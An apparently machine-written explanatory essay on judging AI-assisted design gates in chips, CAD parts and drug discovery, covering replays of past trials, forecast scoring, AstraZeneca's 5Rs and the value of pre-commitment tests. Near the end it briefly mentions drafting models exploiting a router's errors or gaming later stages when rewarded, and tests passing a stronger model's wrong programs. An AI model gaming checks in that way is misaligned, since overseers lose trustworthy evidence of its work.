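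It is harder to work out how well an AI would do without a reviewer. Suppose it would have approved 100 past drafts, and reviewers approved 70 of those, of which 49 succeeded. The outcomes of the other 30 are unknown, so the AI's success rate could be anywhere from 49 to 79 per cent. Combining results from two groups of reviewers can narrow this range, because each group reveals some outcomes that the other doesn't.

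### Replaying past projects

Organisations with old records can test a new gate on finished projects by giving it only the information available at the time and comparing its decisions with the results. In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026) built an open tool that checks evidence about drug targets against the results of past trials. This is a looser comparison because the tool uses recent genetic databases, so some of the evidence may not have existed when the trials began. Using the same commercial trial database as Minikel and colleagues, they confirmed the ratio of about 2.6 in favour of programmes with genetic support.

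The answer depended heavily on the choice of trial records. A well-curated public source gave a ratio of 2.9, but a much larger collection pooled from several public sources gave only about 1.5. ClinVar, a database of disease-causing gene variants, ranked as the strongest source of evidence with the commercial trial records and the weakest with the pooled ones. A company with carelessly merged project records could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about which gate works.

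Kostiuk and colleagues exclude programmes that are still active but have not yet reached the stage in question, because counting them as failures would penalise newer drugs.

A rule that fits past results may also fail on new cases, so it helps to settle on the rule first and then test it against later results. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, checked earlier findings about genetic support against later trials. For diseases caused by a single gene, the advantage of genetically supported targets held up. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that the past programmes in such studies were not selected using genetic evidence, so it is unclear how much a company would gain by choosing targets that way.

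Replays are especially risky with language models, because their training data may include the results. A model that approves every drug that later succeeded may only be reproducing published outcomes. Unpublished company projects are a safer test.

### Prototypes, reference sets and scored forecasts

Small builds can provide outcomes sooner. Several chip designers can share one manufacturing run, and each gets a small test chip. A team can include circuits with good and bad predicted timing to learn whether its software's ranking holds in real silicon. But a test chip can't show how a whole processor behaves under a customer's workload. Similarly, a 3D-printed bracket shows whether the holes line up but reveals little about the strength of a moulded one.

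Scannell and Bosley think experienced drug researchers often sense which tests predict well but give too much weight to speed and cost. They recommend that researchers trust that judgement, even if it means screening a tenth as many compounds. They also recommend recording a test's pedigree, including how well established the theory behind it is. Finally, they propose standard collections of drugs and other well-studied compounds, which laboratories could run through every test for a disease to compare the results. The Liver-Chip study did this on a small scale, using drugs with known effects on people.

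Chip and CAD teams could build similar collections from old designs, including ones that failed. Scannell and Bosley warn that precise measurement is impossible even with such collections. By the time a disease has enough successful drugs to calibrate a test, researchers have less reason to look for another.

The easiest remedy is to have reviewers write down the probability that each design will succeed. The team can later score these forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a reviewer who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. If six of ten designs succeed, a reviewer who gave each one 90 per cent scores 0.33. A reviewer who gave each one 60 per cent scores 0.24, despite not having distinguished the good designs from the bad. Reviewers should also record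 forecasts for rejected designs, in case some go forward.

Scoring a reviewer's forecasts is fairer than counting the approved designs that failed. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes good decisions from good outcomes, because luck affects the result. If managers penalise a reviewer for approving a molecule that failed a cheap test worth trying, the reviewer can most easily avoid another penalty by rejecting more designs, because rejected designs aren't tested and wrongful rejections go unnoticed.

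| Method | Chips | CAD parts | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send random rejected drafts forward | Cheap up to routing, too expensive at tape-out | Cheap in simulation, and a test rig can break parts safely | Possible in cells, but unethical in people if the drug looks unsafe |
| Replay past projects | Few tape-outs per company | Useful if service and warranty records exist | Many past trials, but the records vary in quality |
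| Build something small | Test chips on a shared run | Prototypes, often within days | Tissue chips, which can't show whether a patient improves |
| Score reviewers' forecasts | Results after months | Results after days or years | Results after years |

### AstraZeneca's review of its own projects

AstraZeneca changed its gates after studying its own results. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014), by Cook, Brown and colleagues, reviewed the company's small-molecule drug projects from 2005 to 2010. According to BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018), the company was getting more compounds than average into late-stage development, but they failed there more often. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that lack of efficacy closed 57 per cent of its Phase IIa projects and 88 per cent of its Phase IIb projects. All of those drugs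 had looked effective in laboratory or animal models.

The company adopted five criteria, known as the 5Rs: the right target, the right tissue, the right safety, the right patient and the right commercial potential. "Right tissue" means showing that enough of the drug reaches the part of the body where it has to work. Managers also tried to change the culture so that teams would look for reasons to stop a weak project instead of trying to keep it going.

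In 2005–2010, 4 per cent of the company's candidate drugs got from nomination to the end of Phase III. The company reported 19 per cent for 2012–2016. At the old rate, it needed about 25 candidates for each one that completed Phase III, and at the new rate about five.

That is a large improvement, but it's hard to say what caused it. Filipova and colleagues note that the company changed its target selection, dosing models, patient selection and safety tests at about the same time, so nobody can credit any single change. BioCentury adds that the newer figures cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a harder test. The company's productivity had earlier been below the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. A drug nominated in 2012 would rarely have finished Phase III by 2016, so the 19 per cent presumably combines the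 success rates of different drugs at different phases.

The success rate also leaves out the drugs that the new criteria rejected. A company can raise it by dropping every risky project, including some that would have worked. To judge the 5Rs fully, AstraZeneca would need to know how many good drugs it turned away.

### Paying for evidence before committing

Before an irreversible step, a team has to decide whether to pay for more evidence or go ahead. Suppose a chip will earn $40 million if it works and lose $30 million if it doesn't, and the team thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of working. Taping out now is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 30, or $19 million on average, compared with nothing for cancelling.

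The team could first run the customer's software on an emulator, which is hardware that imitates the chip. Suppose 90 per cent of working designs and 20 per cent of faulty ones would pass. If the team tapes out only after a pass, it will release a working chip 63 per cent of the time and a faulty one 6 per cent of the time. The expected value is 0.63 × 40 − 0.06 × 30, or $23.4 million. The test is worth running if it costs less than $4.4 million, including the cost of any delay. The table shows how this limit changes with other assumptions.

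| Chance the chip works | Working designs that pass | Faulty designs that pass | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | 20% | $4.4 million |
| 70% | 75% | 20% | $0.2 million |
| 70% | 90% | 70% | Nothing |
| 95% | 90% | 20% | Nothing |

In the last two rows, the team should tape out even if the chip fails the test, so it has no reason to pay for the test. In practice, a failed test often points to a fault that engineers can fix, which would make the test more valuable than these figures show.

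The first two rows differ only in how many working designs fail the test. That number determines whether the test is worth millions or almost nothing, but a team that cancels every chip that fails can't learn it from its records. Fixing and building a few of the failed designs, or at least checking whether the reported faults were real, would help the team decide how much to spend on testing the next chip.

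The same reasoning applies to Insilico's decision to skip Phase IIb for rentosertib. The trial would have been worth its cost and delay only if a poor result would have stopped the company from starting Phase III.

### When the tools change before the results arrive

AI tools may change too quickly for any of this to help. Rentosertib's Phase III results are due about ten years after Insilico's software picked the target, and by then the record will describe software that nobody uses. Language models can change a lot even in nine months, the time between Jalapeño's tape-out and its published measurements.

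A serious objection to using old results to judge a new drafting AI is that the share of good drafts and the kinds of mistake can both change. In Iyengar's data, for example, the programming tests let through a far larger share of a stronger model's wrong programs than of a weaker model's.

Changing the drafting model is a weaker objection to keeping the results, because some of what a team learns is about the test or the world. If timing after routing predicts the speed of real chips made with a certain process, it will probably do so for a new model's layouts too, unless they are very unusual or the model has learned to exploit the router's errors. If blocking TNIK doesn't help patients, a molecule that blocks it better won't help them either.

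A team can also test a new AI judge on the day it is released by having it score archived drafts with known outcomes, provided the archive includes the original files and the results weren't in the judge's training data. Using the same results to reward the drafting agent is riskier, because it can bring back the incentive to game later stages.

A team that switches to a new version of its drafting AI needs fresh evidence. It can give the old and new versions the same briefs, take a random sample of drafts from each through the later stages, and require a person to approve anything irreversible until it has enough results. Collecting them might take a week for cable clips. For drugs, a new model will be obsolete before its Phase III results arrive, so the team has to rely on what earlier trials showed about the targets and the tests.
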